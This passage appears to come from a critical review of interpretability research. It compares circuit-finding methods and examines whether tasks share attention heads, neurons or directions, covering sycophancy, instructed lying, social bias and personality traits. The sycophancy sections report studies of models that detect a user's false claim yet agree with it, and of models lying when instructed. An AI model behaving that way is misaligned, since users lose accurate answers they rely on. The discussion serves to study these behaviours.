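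Attention patterns show where a head reads from, but not what it writes or whether later components use that output. They also give no information about the 14 MLP blocks, which have no attention. Most of the shared core in this model is therefore still unexplained.

### Relevance patching against EAP-IG

The results so far all rely on EAP-IG. Li and Subramani repeated the main comparison with relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced.

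Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a component's activation by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on it:

$$\hat S_c^{\,\mathrm{RelP}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \rho_c$$

RelP uses $\rho_c$ in place of the gradient. This value comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to how much they contributed. The rules for dividing the score aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer. To apply them to a transformer, RelP treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the attention weights and the factor that rescales activations, so the remaining computation is simple enough to trace in one pass.

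In the example of a logit difference that stops rising once an activation reaches 1, attribution patching missed the effect of changing the activation from 2 to 0. RelP can instead use the ratio of output to input, which is 1/2. Multiplying this ratio by the change in activation gives −2 × 1/2 = −1, which is the true effect. The two match exactly only because the corrupted activation is 0. If it were 0.5, the true effect would be −0.5 but the RelP score would be −0.75.

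Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the patching results, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller. These tests didn't include EAP-IG.

The comparisons with integrated gradients are closer. In Pythia-70M, a small model, Jafari and colleagues found that feature circuits from the two methods were about equally faithful on subject-verb agreement, although RelP needed only one backward pass while integrated gradients took ten steps. Arora and colleagues found that RelP did better in almost all of their settings, including for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

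In Li and Subramani's study, EAP-IG and RelP component scores on the same example had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for whole components and 0.16 for neurons. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks were much more alike, with an index of 0.56.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the two methods score whole components rather than from gradients. The researchers' version of EAP-IG scores edges, then adds up the absolute scores of all the edges leaving a component. Components in early layers have more outgoing edges, so they have more scores to add up. RelP scores each component directly and keeps the sign, so a component that pushes against the right answer ranks near the bottom instead of near the top. These choices could help explain why EAP-IG selected more components from early layers. Applying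 both methods to nodes in the same way would show how much disagreement remains.

The contrast between units survived the change of method, although it was weaker:

| Measure | EAP-IG | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse, whole components | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Median reuse, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, whole components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

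With RelP, whole-component circuits also overlapped less between tasks, with an average index of about 0.38. The remaining overlap made more sense, because CopyColors and the two ARC tasks had indices of 0.46 to 0.86 with one another. The claim that neurons are more specific than whole components is therefore more reliable than any single overlap figure.

Agreement with a known circuit isn't enough to decide which method to trust. In their 2024 study, Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest plain EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. Méloux and colleagues also warn that RelP doesn't avoid every source of instability, because it still averages scores over a limited set of examples and applies a cutoff.

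### Infrastructure, superposition or reuse

Li and Subramani offer three explanations for the overlap between whole-component circuits. One is that MLP blocks do general work that any task would need, which may include storing knowledge, turning tokens into more useful representations or adjusting information about position. The circuits in Llama-3.2-3B support this explanation, since MLP blocks make up 4% of the model's components but up to 41% of a circuit.

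The researchers' analysis of OLMo-2-1B during training gives some indirect support. They found circuits at ten checkpoints, using 500 examples per task and a stricter threshold of P = 95%. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44–67%, and then fell. On addition, for example, it was between 7% and 19% for the rest of the main training stage. But the model was near chance on addition, CopyColors and the ARC tasks for most of that stage. Components that recur before a model can do a task can't be a working mechanism for it, and are more likely to be parts that affect the output on almost any prompt.

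Superposition could produce the same overlap even if the tasks share no operation, because two tasks can rely on different features in the same block. This explanation predicts the sharp fall in overlap from whole components to neurons.

The results also depend on which small units are compared. Li and Subramani scored the hidden units inside MLP blocks, not the individual numbers in a block's output. Arora and colleagues found that, for subject-verb agreement, circuits built from hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those built from block outputs. They think this is because each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which creates pressure for meaningful properties to align with single units. There is no similar pressure on the individual numbers in a block's output. Two studies that both compare "neurons" may therefore get different results if one uses hidden units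 and the other uses outputs.

In a preliminary test by Li and Subramani on Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits failed to be both consistent and specific. They might be expected to be both if superposition were the whole problem, so the result doesn't support the idea that researchers only need to replace neurons with features. However, one model is not much evidence, and another set of learned features might do better.

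Neurons may also be inconsistent simply because examples of the same task differ. A model adding 47 and 63 may need neurons that respond to those numbers and play no part in adding 12 and 25. Such neurons could be part of a regular method of addition, but they would appear in fewer than half of the examples. Wording has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, and they ran their analysis separately for each template.

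The remaining explanation is useful reuse. Training may favour general operations that a model can apply in many settings, such as retrieving a word from the prompt. On this view, the shared core is part of how each task works and deserves study in its own right. The layer 15 head in Llama-3.2-3B is a plausible example, but Li and Subramani didn't test whether it does the same job in each task. For the MLP blocks, the low overlap among neurons favours superposition over reuse of one detailed computation. General infrastructure and superposition can coexist, since a block could support every task in some ways while using different neurons for specialised work.

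### What shared heads say about a shared algorithm

Merullo and colleagues interpreted the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects as evidence that GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same process for both. Li and Subramani found comparable overlap between whole-component circuits for tasks that share no obvious algorithm, such as addition and science questions. Their CopyColors task resembles Colored Objects, but its circuit overlapped with the addition circuit to a similar degree. High overlap alone is therefore poor evidence for a shared algorithm.

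The two studies counted different components, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, while MLP blocks account for much of the overlap in Li and Subramani's study. In Llama-3.2-3B, each task's circuit contains more than 30 heads, but all six share only three. The year-completion control in GPT-2 Medium also suggests that the 78% overlap didn't come only from heads that every task needs.

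The case for a shared algorithm in GPT-2 Medium depends more on the repair experiment. Li and Subramani's cross-ablations can't show whether two tasks share an algorithm, because removing a component that both tasks need will make both fail, whether or not they use it in the same way.

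## Sycophancy, lying and opinion agreement

A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have missed the mistake, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey tried to distinguish the two by comparing the attention heads that respond to a user's false belief with those that respond to a false statement nobody is defending. If the two sets largely overlap, a model that gives in to the user probably still detects the error.

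### Ranking heads on two kinds of error

Pandey used 400 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In the sycophancy prompts, a user gives one of the two answers and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other prompts, the model reads a statement containing one of the answers and must say whether it is true or false. Pandey calls the second task factual lying, although the model only judges a statement. The two tasks used different questions, so a head couldn't rank highly on both just by recognising the same names.

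A head's score is the length of the average change in its output when the answer is wrong instead of right:

$$w_h = \big\lVert W_O\,(\bar v_h^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar v_h^{\,\text{right}}) \big\rVert$$

Here $\bar v_h$ is the average of what head $h$ has gathered from the prompt at the last token, and $W_O$ is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. The score needs no patching, so it takes little enough compute to use on models with thousands of heads. But it measures how much a head's output changes, not how much the head affects the answer.

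The sycophancy score compares users who are wrong with users who are right, regardless of whether the model agrees or resists. A head could therefore rank highly on both tasks because it responds to incorrect answers, even if it has no influence on whether the model agrees with a user who is wrong.

For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ for each task, rounded up. The study covered twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and six of them show the range:

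| Model | Heads | Top set | Shared | Overlap fraction | Ratio to chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 | 58% | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 | 67% | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% | 47 |

The median overlap fraction was 67%, with no obvious trend by size. This fraction is better for comparing models than the ratio to chance, which rises with size only because of how the top sets are chosen. Each set contains $k = \sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads, so two random sets share about one head in any model. If the tasks share a fraction $f$ of their top heads, the ratio is therefore about $f\sqrt{N}$. The tasks share 67% of their top heads in both Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, but the ratio is nearly twice as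 high in Qwen2.5-72B because it has more heads.

### How much of the overlap concerns correctness

Some heads would probably rank highly on almost any contrast. To estimate how many, Pandey replaced the true-or-false task on Gemma-2-2B with other tasks. A factual question-answering task that still involved judging correctness shared 13 of its 15 top heads with sycophancy. When the task didn't involve judging correctness, only five were shared. So about eight of the 13 shared heads seem to depend on judging correctness, and the other five are the baseline overlap expected without it.

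The overlap is smaller at the level of sparse autoencoder features. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and judging statements shared 41 of their top 100 features. Classifying the sentiment of film reviews shared 24 with sycophancy and 32 with judging statements. Pandey concludes that the model has some general machinery for evaluating statements, with an extra emphasis on factual correctness. That seems fair, though the sentiment figures support the extra emphasis less strongly than the head counts from Gemma-2-2B do.

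A bigger concern is that the ranking may favour heads with large outputs. Pandey excluded Gemma-3-27B from part of the analysis for this reason. Its first-layer heads had outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, so they dominated the rankings for both tasks. The two rankings shared eight of their top 15 heads, even though those heads' outputs for the two tasks were almost unrelated.

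Activation patching avoids this problem because it measures each head's effect on the answer. When Pandey ranked heads that way, the top 15 for the two tasks shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B, where the less compute-intensive score had given an overlap of 66%. Many heads in that model seem to respond to errors in both tasks without being among the most important for either answer. Pandey didn't patch individual heads in any model above 8 billion weights, so the high overlaps at 70 billion depend on the less compute-intensive score.

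### Lying on instruction

Pandey then added a third task, in which the prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and asks it to assert a wrong answer. The control prompt tells it to be honest and answer truthfully. On Gemma-2-2B, the top 15 heads for instructed lying and the top 15 for sycophancy had six in common, only one more than the floor of five.

The overlap was 25–40% in five of the seven models, 62% in Mixtral-8x7B and 74% in Qwen3-8B. Pandey writes that the same head set emerges in all three tasks, but this describes only Mixtral and Qwen3 well. Low overlap is unsurprising because the two prompts differ in their instructions as well as in whether the answer is right, and many heads may respond to the instructions.

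The three-way claim therefore depends mostly on edges, the connections from one head to another and from heads to the output. Pandey measured the effects of individual edges using path patching. On Gemma-2-2B, 216 edges belonged to the circuits for all three tasks, and their effects correlated at 0.97 or higher for each pair of tasks. On Phi-4, the correlations were 0.988 or higher, although the top heads for instructed lying and sycophancy overlapped by only 25%.

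These correlations are high, but they cover only the 216 edges common to all three tasks. They therefore measure how similar the shared part is across tasks, not how large it is. A few strong edges can also push a correlation close to 1 even if the rest are unrelated. Repeating the calculation with the sentiment task would show how much of the agreement comes from connections that matter on any prompt.

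Edges from shared heads mattered more than other edges in every model and task that Pandey tested. On Phi-4, edges from shared heads restored 90–102% of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts for all three tasks. On Llama-3.3-70B, their average effect was 2,248 times that of other edges for sycophancy and 1,732 times for judging statements, but only six times for instructed lying. Instructed lying seems to use some of the same connections but also to rely on other heads, at least in the larger model. The evidence that sycophancy and judging statements share heads is therefore much stronger than the evidence that all three tasks do.

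### Silencing the shared heads

The interventions are stronger evidence than the ranking, because ranking heads by their response to errors doesn't show that those heads affect sycophancy. Silencing Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed near 69%. This shifted the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91. Silencing other heads with equally large output weights shifted it by only 0.61, so the size of the weights alone doesn't explain the result.

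On Pandey's view, these heads pass on a signal that the claim is wrong, and without that signal the model agrees. Two other results make this harder to accept:

- Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B had the opposite effect and cut agreement by 61 percentage points. Factual accuracy was 50% before and after, which is little reassurance. Qwen3-8B originally agreed with every wrong user, and a model that accepts every claim would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements.
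- Pandey also disabled all the attention heads in Gemma-2-2B and then restored the top shared heads. Two heads were enough to bring sycophancy back to its normal level, and it overshot to 58%, from a baseline of 32%. Removing only the shared heads and keeping only a couple of them therefore both increased agreement, which is odd if their role is to resist it.

The heads clearly affect how Gemma-2-2B answers "Am I correct?", but they might carry several signals or just make "yes" less likely. Measuring how often the model agrees with users who are right, before and after silencing the heads, would help distinguish these two explanations.

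Tests on two models with 70 billion weights did not show that the shared heads are necessary for sycophancy. Replacing the outputs of Llama-3.1-70B's 57 shared heads with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points (confidence interval −10 to +17), an effect indistinguishable from that of replacing the outputs of random heads. Sycophancy rose by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B, a later release with the same base weights and updated post-training. Pandey infers that large models encode the signal redundantly, so other heads can take over, and that the shared heads are sufficient but not necessary.

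Redundancy is plausible, but the evidence that the shared heads are sufficient to produce the behaviour is modest. Restoring their clean activations recovered about 13% of the gap between corrupted and clean prompts in each Llama model, compared with roughly nothing for random heads.

Pandey also relies on a test in which removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Because this removes what every component writes along that direction, the test can't show that these particular heads are responsible.

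The size and type of the intervention may partly explain the failure. The shared heads make up about 1% of the heads in Llama-3.1-70B and 6% in Gemma-2-2B. When Pandey set the 51 shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B to zero instead of their averages, the logit difference moved by 4.60, compared with 0.17 for heads with equally large weights. Disabling progressively more of the next-ranked heads would directly test for redundancy.

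The two Llama releases show that overlap predicts behaviour poorly. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5% between them, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. In a more controlled experiment, Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with users who were wrong. Its sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained on sycophancy prompts still detected false statements about as well as before.

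### Sharing a component and sharing a direction

Many opinions have no right answer, so a model can agree with them without getting a fact wrong. Pandey used prompts about contested claims, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and compared agreeing with disagreeing. On Gemma-2-2B, four of the top 15 heads were the same for opinions, sycophancy and judging statements, and on Llama-3.3-70B, 29 of the top 72 were. Pandey correctly describes the overlap on Gemma-2-2B as 51 times chance, but the ratio is that high because three random sets of 15 would share only 0.08 heads on average.

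Pandey compared what is written in each case using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite. For opinions and factual correctness, the similarity was between −0.14 and 0.14 on every model tested. For sycophancy and judging statements, the outputs of the top 20 heads had an average similarity of 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

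A residual stream with just two dimensions shows how behaviours can share a head without sharing a direction. Suppose one head's output changes as follows:

| Contrast | Change in the head's output | Length | Cosine with the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User is wrong or right | (4, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Statement is false or true | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.96 |
| Model agrees or disagrees with an opinion | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 |

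All three changes have length 5, so the head gets the same score for each behaviour and could appear in all three top sets. Silencing the head would remove all three signals. Removing the direction (4, 3) from the stream would remove the first signal and most of the second but leave the third unchanged. Conversely, if one head writes (4, 3) for sycophancy and a different head writes (4, 3) for false statements, the behaviours share a direction but no component.

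Studies of heads and studies of directions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of behaviours and both be correct. Steering along one direction may change one behaviour without the other, even if disabling the head would disrupt both.

The opinion result is less surprising than it first seems, because the factual contrasts compare wrong claims with right ones, while the opinion contrast compares agreeing with disagreeing. The nearly perpendicular directions may only show that models represent correctness and agreement differently. They leave open whether giving in on a fact resembles giving in on an opinion.

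Silencing the heads common to all three tasks pushed Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreeing with opinions, but reduced agreement in Llama-3.3-70B by 6.5 points. Pandey therefore doesn't claim that the heads have a consistent role in opinion agreement.

Even for sycophancy and judging statements, the shared direction is weak in some models. The two directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream had a cosine of 0.44, while 95% of runs with shuffled labels gave 0.38 or less. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosine was 0.66, further above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.50.

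### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, with genuine agreement, where the claim is true, and with praise of the user. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it. They used nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, mainly in Qwen3-30B, and compared the directions that the datasets had in common.

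In layers 2 to 10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine had dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the two directions partly realigned from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2.

The low cosine at layer 25 doesn't mean that the two kinds of agreement have nothing in common. Suppose the model has one signal for agreeing, with strength $a$, and a separate signal for whether the claim is true, with strength $t$. Genuine agreement then points along $(a, t)$ and sycophantic agreement along $(a, -t)$, and the cosine between them is

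$$\frac{a^2 - t^2}{a^2 + t^2}$$

In early layers, the model has barely computed whether the claim is true, so $t$ is small and the cosine is close to 1. When $t$ reaches about 93% of $a$, the cosine falls to 0.07, although both behaviours still use the same agreement signal.

Steering tests whether the directions work independently. On average across the layers of Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and neither of the other behaviours by much more than one point. Subtracting the genuine direction reduced genuine agreement by 8.7 points, again with little effect on the others.

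However, a single agreement signal could have produced much the same result. The model could answer all the questions correctly, so before steering it agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers steered false agreement up and genuine agreement down. Turning up a shared signal would have increased false agreement when genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and turning it down would have reduced genuine agreement when false agreement was already near zero.

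Their test on common misconceptions avoids most of this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with misinformation, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering along the genuine direction still changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour, and steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of agreement can be partly separated.

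The evidence on praise is stronger, because adding the praise direction could have reduced genuine agreement or increased false agreement, but it did very little of either in both Qwen models. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points on average and the most affected other behaviour by 7.9.

All of these experiments used the residual stream, and the researchers list attention and MLP activations as untested. Pandey didn't study praise, so neither project shows which attention heads produce it.

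### Where the findings conflict

Pandey finds that a model's activations differ when the user is wrong, and Vennemeyer and colleagues find that they differ when the model agrees with a false claim instead of a true one. Both results suggest that models often register an error while going along with it. Pandey describes sycophancy as a shared circuit and Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as several separate behaviours, mostly because Pandey counts attention heads while Vennemeyer and colleagues compare directions in the activations. The two studies also compare different behaviours.

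The findings on truth and sycophancy conflict more directly. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied whether models keep a correct first answer when the user doubts it. They trained a probe on each attention head in Gemma-3-4B to distinguish giving in from holding firm. Only about a third of the 32 heads with the most accurate probes were also among the top 32 for truthfulness, and the sycophancy and truthfulness probes on each head had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering along the truthful direction made answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often the model gave in.

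Pandey attributes the low overlap to differences in prompt format and says that using identical templates for both tasks avoids the problem. But Pandey's own templates differ, since one asks "Am I correct?" and the other asks whether a statement is true or false.

The choice of contrast explains the gap better. In the experiment by Genadi and colleagues, the user always doubts a correct answer. A head that only detects the user's error would behave the same whether or not the model gave in, so it would rank low for sycophancy. Pandey's contrast ranks such a head near the top, so that study mainly finds heads that register errors, while Genadi and colleagues find heads involved in yielding to the user. Even the negative cosine between the two probes is compatible with a small shared signal, because one probe points towards true answers and the other towards abandoning them.

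Probe results are harder to reconcile. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement and applied them to sycophantic lies, in which a model replaces its own answer with the user's. The probes ranked random pairs correctly 62% of the time on the chat version of Llama-70B and 59% on Llama-8B. Pandey's probes, trained in the other direction, scored about 84% on three models.

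The studies by Pandey and by Ying and colleagues differ more importantly in their data than in how they trained their probes. Pandey read the activations before the model answered and tested only whether the user was wrong, which is close to testing whether a statement is false. Ying and colleagues read them during the answer and looked for cases in which the model had changed its position to agree with the user. Pandey attributes the gap between the results to method, arguing that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up details specific to one task, while differences between averages capture what the tasks share. That can't account for the gap, because Pandey's successful probes were also trained on the full residual stream, using logistic regression as Ying and colleagues did.

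A common direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, and it worked well on all of them. They argue that models have some truth directions that apply almost everywhere and others that apply only to particular kinds of statement, and that a probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of both.

They also found that ordinary cosine similarity predicts transfer only moderately well, because it ignores how much the activations vary along each dimension. Suppose two probes point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If the activations have a variance of 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, and the two probes will rank most examples alike. The weighted measure explained 98% of the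 variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The near-zero cosines for opinions and for sycophantic agreement may therefore understate how much those behaviours share.

Post-training seems to affect directions more than the number of shared heads. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes detected sycophantic lies better in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B (74%) than in the chat versions. Pandey found that the shared heads largely survived the later update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B. Both results can hold because training can change what a head writes without changing which heads respond most strongly. But they cover different stages of training, and nobody has tracked both heads and directions from a base model to its chat version on the same prompts.

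## Social biases, personality traits, emotions and refusals

Gender bias and age bias are variants of one concept, as are anger and fear, so a model could plausibly use much the same components for both variants in each pair. Published overlaps range from below chance to 81% of the components compared. Much of this spread comes from what researchers compare each variant with. If they compare angry and fearful replies with neutral ones, a component that makes any reply more emotional will rank highly for both emotions. If they compare each with replies that express other emotions, that component will drop out of both rankings.

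### Seven dimensions of social bias

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for the neurons behind stereotypes about gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the group named and turned each pair into a fill-in-the-blank prompt. For "___ are always too sensitive about things", the stereotyped answer is "Women" and the alternative is "Men". The prompts were in English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

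The measure of bias on a prompt is the gap between the model's probabilities for the two answers. To score a neuron, the researchers raised its activation from zero to its normal value $w$ in $m = 20$ steps and averaged the gradient of the gap:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2 = \frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial\big[P(d_1) - P(d_2)\big]}{\partial a}\right|_{a = \frac{k}{m}w}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $d_1$ is the stereotyped answer and $d_2$ is the alternative. The averaging resembles EAP-IG, but it starts from zero instead of a corrupted prompt. For each dimension, the top-k set was the 500 highest-scoring neurons.

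| Model | MLP neurons | Average overlap fraction | Highest average | Lowest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 458,000 | 29% | Social class (39%) | Disability (14%) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 352,000 | 42% | Religion (49%) | Sexual orientation (37%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 348,000 | 52% | Nationality (60%) | Gender (37%) |

Individual pairs shared between 11.4% (57 neurons) and 80.8% of their top 500 neurons. Two random sets of 500 would share less than one neuron on average. Most of the top neurons in Llama are in its last two layers, but this can't explain the overlap, because two random sets of 500 drawn only from those layers would share about nine.

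Gamboa and colleagues conclude that gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent bias in general. The averages support this only for Llama. Gender has the lowest average of the seven dimensions in Gemma, and religion has the highest in Olmo. Disability differs from the other dimensions in Llama, but its ranking is noisier because it had the fewest prompts (184, compared with 1,372 for sexual orientation).

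It is also unclear how many of the shared neurons have to do with bias, because the prompts for every dimension used the same instruction and required the name of a social group. The score also depends on the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so a neuron can score highly by raising both. Suppose the stereotyped answer has a probability of 3% and the alternative 1%. A neuron that doubles both widens the gap from 2 points to 4, although the stereotyped answer is still three times as likely. Such a neuron could rank highly for any dimension on which the stereotyped answer is already more likely. Scoring neurons by their effect on the ratio of the two probabilities would avoid this problem.

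Setting the neurons to zero reduced a separate measure of bias by 85% in Llama, 26% in Olmo and 22% in Gemma. That measure uses questions whose right answer is "unknown", and a model that picked between the groups at random would score zero. Llama's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 53% to 43%, so part of the 85% may reflect damage to the model. Olmo's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so its smaller reduction in bias is easier to interpret. Gamboa and colleagues report these effects by language, not by dimension of bias. A cross-ablation, such as silencing the age neurons and measuring gender bias, would test sharing more directly.

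They also compared languages, using the same models and set size. Pairs of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their top neurons, generally less than pairs of bias dimensions did. In Gemma, for example, English and Chinese shared about 21%, while age and disability shared 43%. The comparison favours higher overlap between dimensions, because most of them drew on the same mixture of languages. The researchers suggest that Filipino had low overlap with the other languages because models are trained on less of it. The difference in topic could also be responsible, because the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexual orientation, while those in the other languages covered all seven dimensions.

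### A change of wording

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used plain EAP to rank the edges behind gender bias and nationality bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. For nationality, the score was the total probability of positive words among the ten most likely next words. For gender, it was the total probability of male words. In the corrupted prompts, they replaced the nationality with "Emirati" or the occupation with "broadcaster", because the models showed little or no bias on those words.

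In all three models, the top edges for gender bias and nationality bias had minimal or no overlap. The researchers infer that models handle different biases with largely separate circuits. However, the two sets of prompts also call for different kinds of words. A typical nationality prompt, "Afghan people are so", calls for an adjective, while a typical gender prompt, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", calls for a word such as "him" or "her".

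Chandna and colleagues also tried a second wording for each bias, and their results suggest that such differences matter a great deal.

| Bias | First wording | Second wording | Overlap of top edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | Afghan people are so | As expected, Afghan people are so | Minimal |
| Gender | The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded | The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised | Substantial |

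Adding "As expected" barely changes the meaning of the nationality prompt, yet the versions with and without it shared few edges. The two gender prompts describe opposite events but have the same grammatical form, and they shared many edges. Chandna and colleagues think this difference shows that models represent gender more consistently than nationality. A simpler explanation is that the overlap depends on the sentence template, which would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that different templates for one task activate different circuits. Adding "As expected" to the gender prompts would help separate the two explanations.

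If the template matters this much, the low overlap between the two biases is weak evidence about the biases themselves. The template's effect could also help explain the conflict with the neuron study, which used the same prompt format for all seven dimensions. The studies also differ in that one compared edges and the other neurons.

Even the claim of minimal overlap needs some qualification. In GPT-2 Large, the edge from the last MLP block to the output ranks first for both nationality bias and gender bias. With the first wording of each, positive nationality bias and male gender bias share two of their top three edges. These shared edges probably matter for many predictions, as the shared edges between MLP blocks did in the study of language and functional tasks.

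The edge rankings are also unstable. Fine-tuning the models on Shakespeare noticeably changed the top edges for nationality bias, even though it did not alter the models' bias. The maximum overlap in these comparisons may therefore be well below 100%.

The edges involved in bias also affect other tasks. Corrupting GPT-2 Small's top nationality edges reduced nationality bias by 36%, but it also reduced performance by 23% on judging whether sentences are grammatical and by 20% on recognising names. Corrupting the gender edges was more selective, reducing gender bias by 22% and performance on the same two tasks by less than 3%.

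### Personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait, and asked it to name the trait each statement describes. They then looked for MLP neurons that responded to one trait more than to the other four.

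For each neuron, they sorted the statements from highest to lowest activation and calculated the average precision for each trait. To do this, they went down the list and, at each statement about the trait, noted what share of the statements so far concerned that trait. The average of those shares is the score, which is 1 if all 12 statements about the trait come first. The top set for each trait was the 10% of neurons with the highest scores.

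Independently drawn sets of neurons of this size would have an expected Jaccard index of 0.053. The index for every pair of traits was far below that, and Harada and Hamada conclude that the model represents the traits with largely separate neurons.

This conclusion is doubtful because the scoring rule works against shared neurons. The table shows three possible neurons that respond only to agreeableness and conscientiousness.

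| Order of the first 24 statements | Score for agreeableness | Score for conscientiousness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agreeableness, then all conscientiousness | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Alternating, with agreeableness first | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| All conscientiousness, then all agreeableness | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The neuron with the alternating order responds about equally to both traits and to nothing else, so a search for shared neurons should find it. With a cutoff of 0.6, it belongs to neither top set, while each of the other two neurons belongs to one. A neuron that responded equally to all five traits would score no higher than one that ordered the statements at random. A lower cutoff would include some shared neurons, but they would always be at a disadvantage.

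Overlap would fall below the usual chance level even if the neurons' rankings were unrelated to personality. Only one statement can occupy each place in the list, so a neuron that ranks agreeableness near the top must rank other traits lower. If a neuron orders the statements at random, its average ranks for any two of the five traits have a correlation of −1/4. As a rough estimate, assuming normally distributed scores with that correlation, two top-10% sets would share about 4% of their neurons instead of 10%, and the Jaccard index would be about 0.02, or 0.4 times Harada and Hamada's baseline. Shuffling the trait labels and repeating the selection would give a fairer baseline.

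Harada and Hamada acknowledge that they searched for neurons that distinguish one trait from the rest, not for neurons that respond to several. They still contrast their results with human psychology, since agreeable people tend to be conscientious too, but the neurons for these two traits overlapped relatively little. The selection rule could produce this low overlap even if the model treats the two traits as similar, because many of the neurons they share would score poorly on both.

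The task may also increase the separation, because the researchers measured activations at the last token, just before the model names a trait. Some of the selected neurons may simply promote a trait's name, such as "Extraversion" or "Agreeableness". The experiment examines how a model classifies statements about personality, and the neurons might have little to do with how it behaves when it acts agreeable or anxious.

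The intervention results were less clear than the overlap figures. The researchers set the top 30% of neurons for a trait to values near the extremes of their normal range. For some traits, a probe on layer 16 then detected the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answers were harder to control, and attempts to produce "Agreeableness" or "Negative Emotionality" often produced "Extraversion" instead. This might be because Extraversion shares a relatively high proportion of its neurons with several other traits. It might equally be because the model tends to answer "Extraversion" when something disrupts its processing.

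### Emotions in neurons and attention heads

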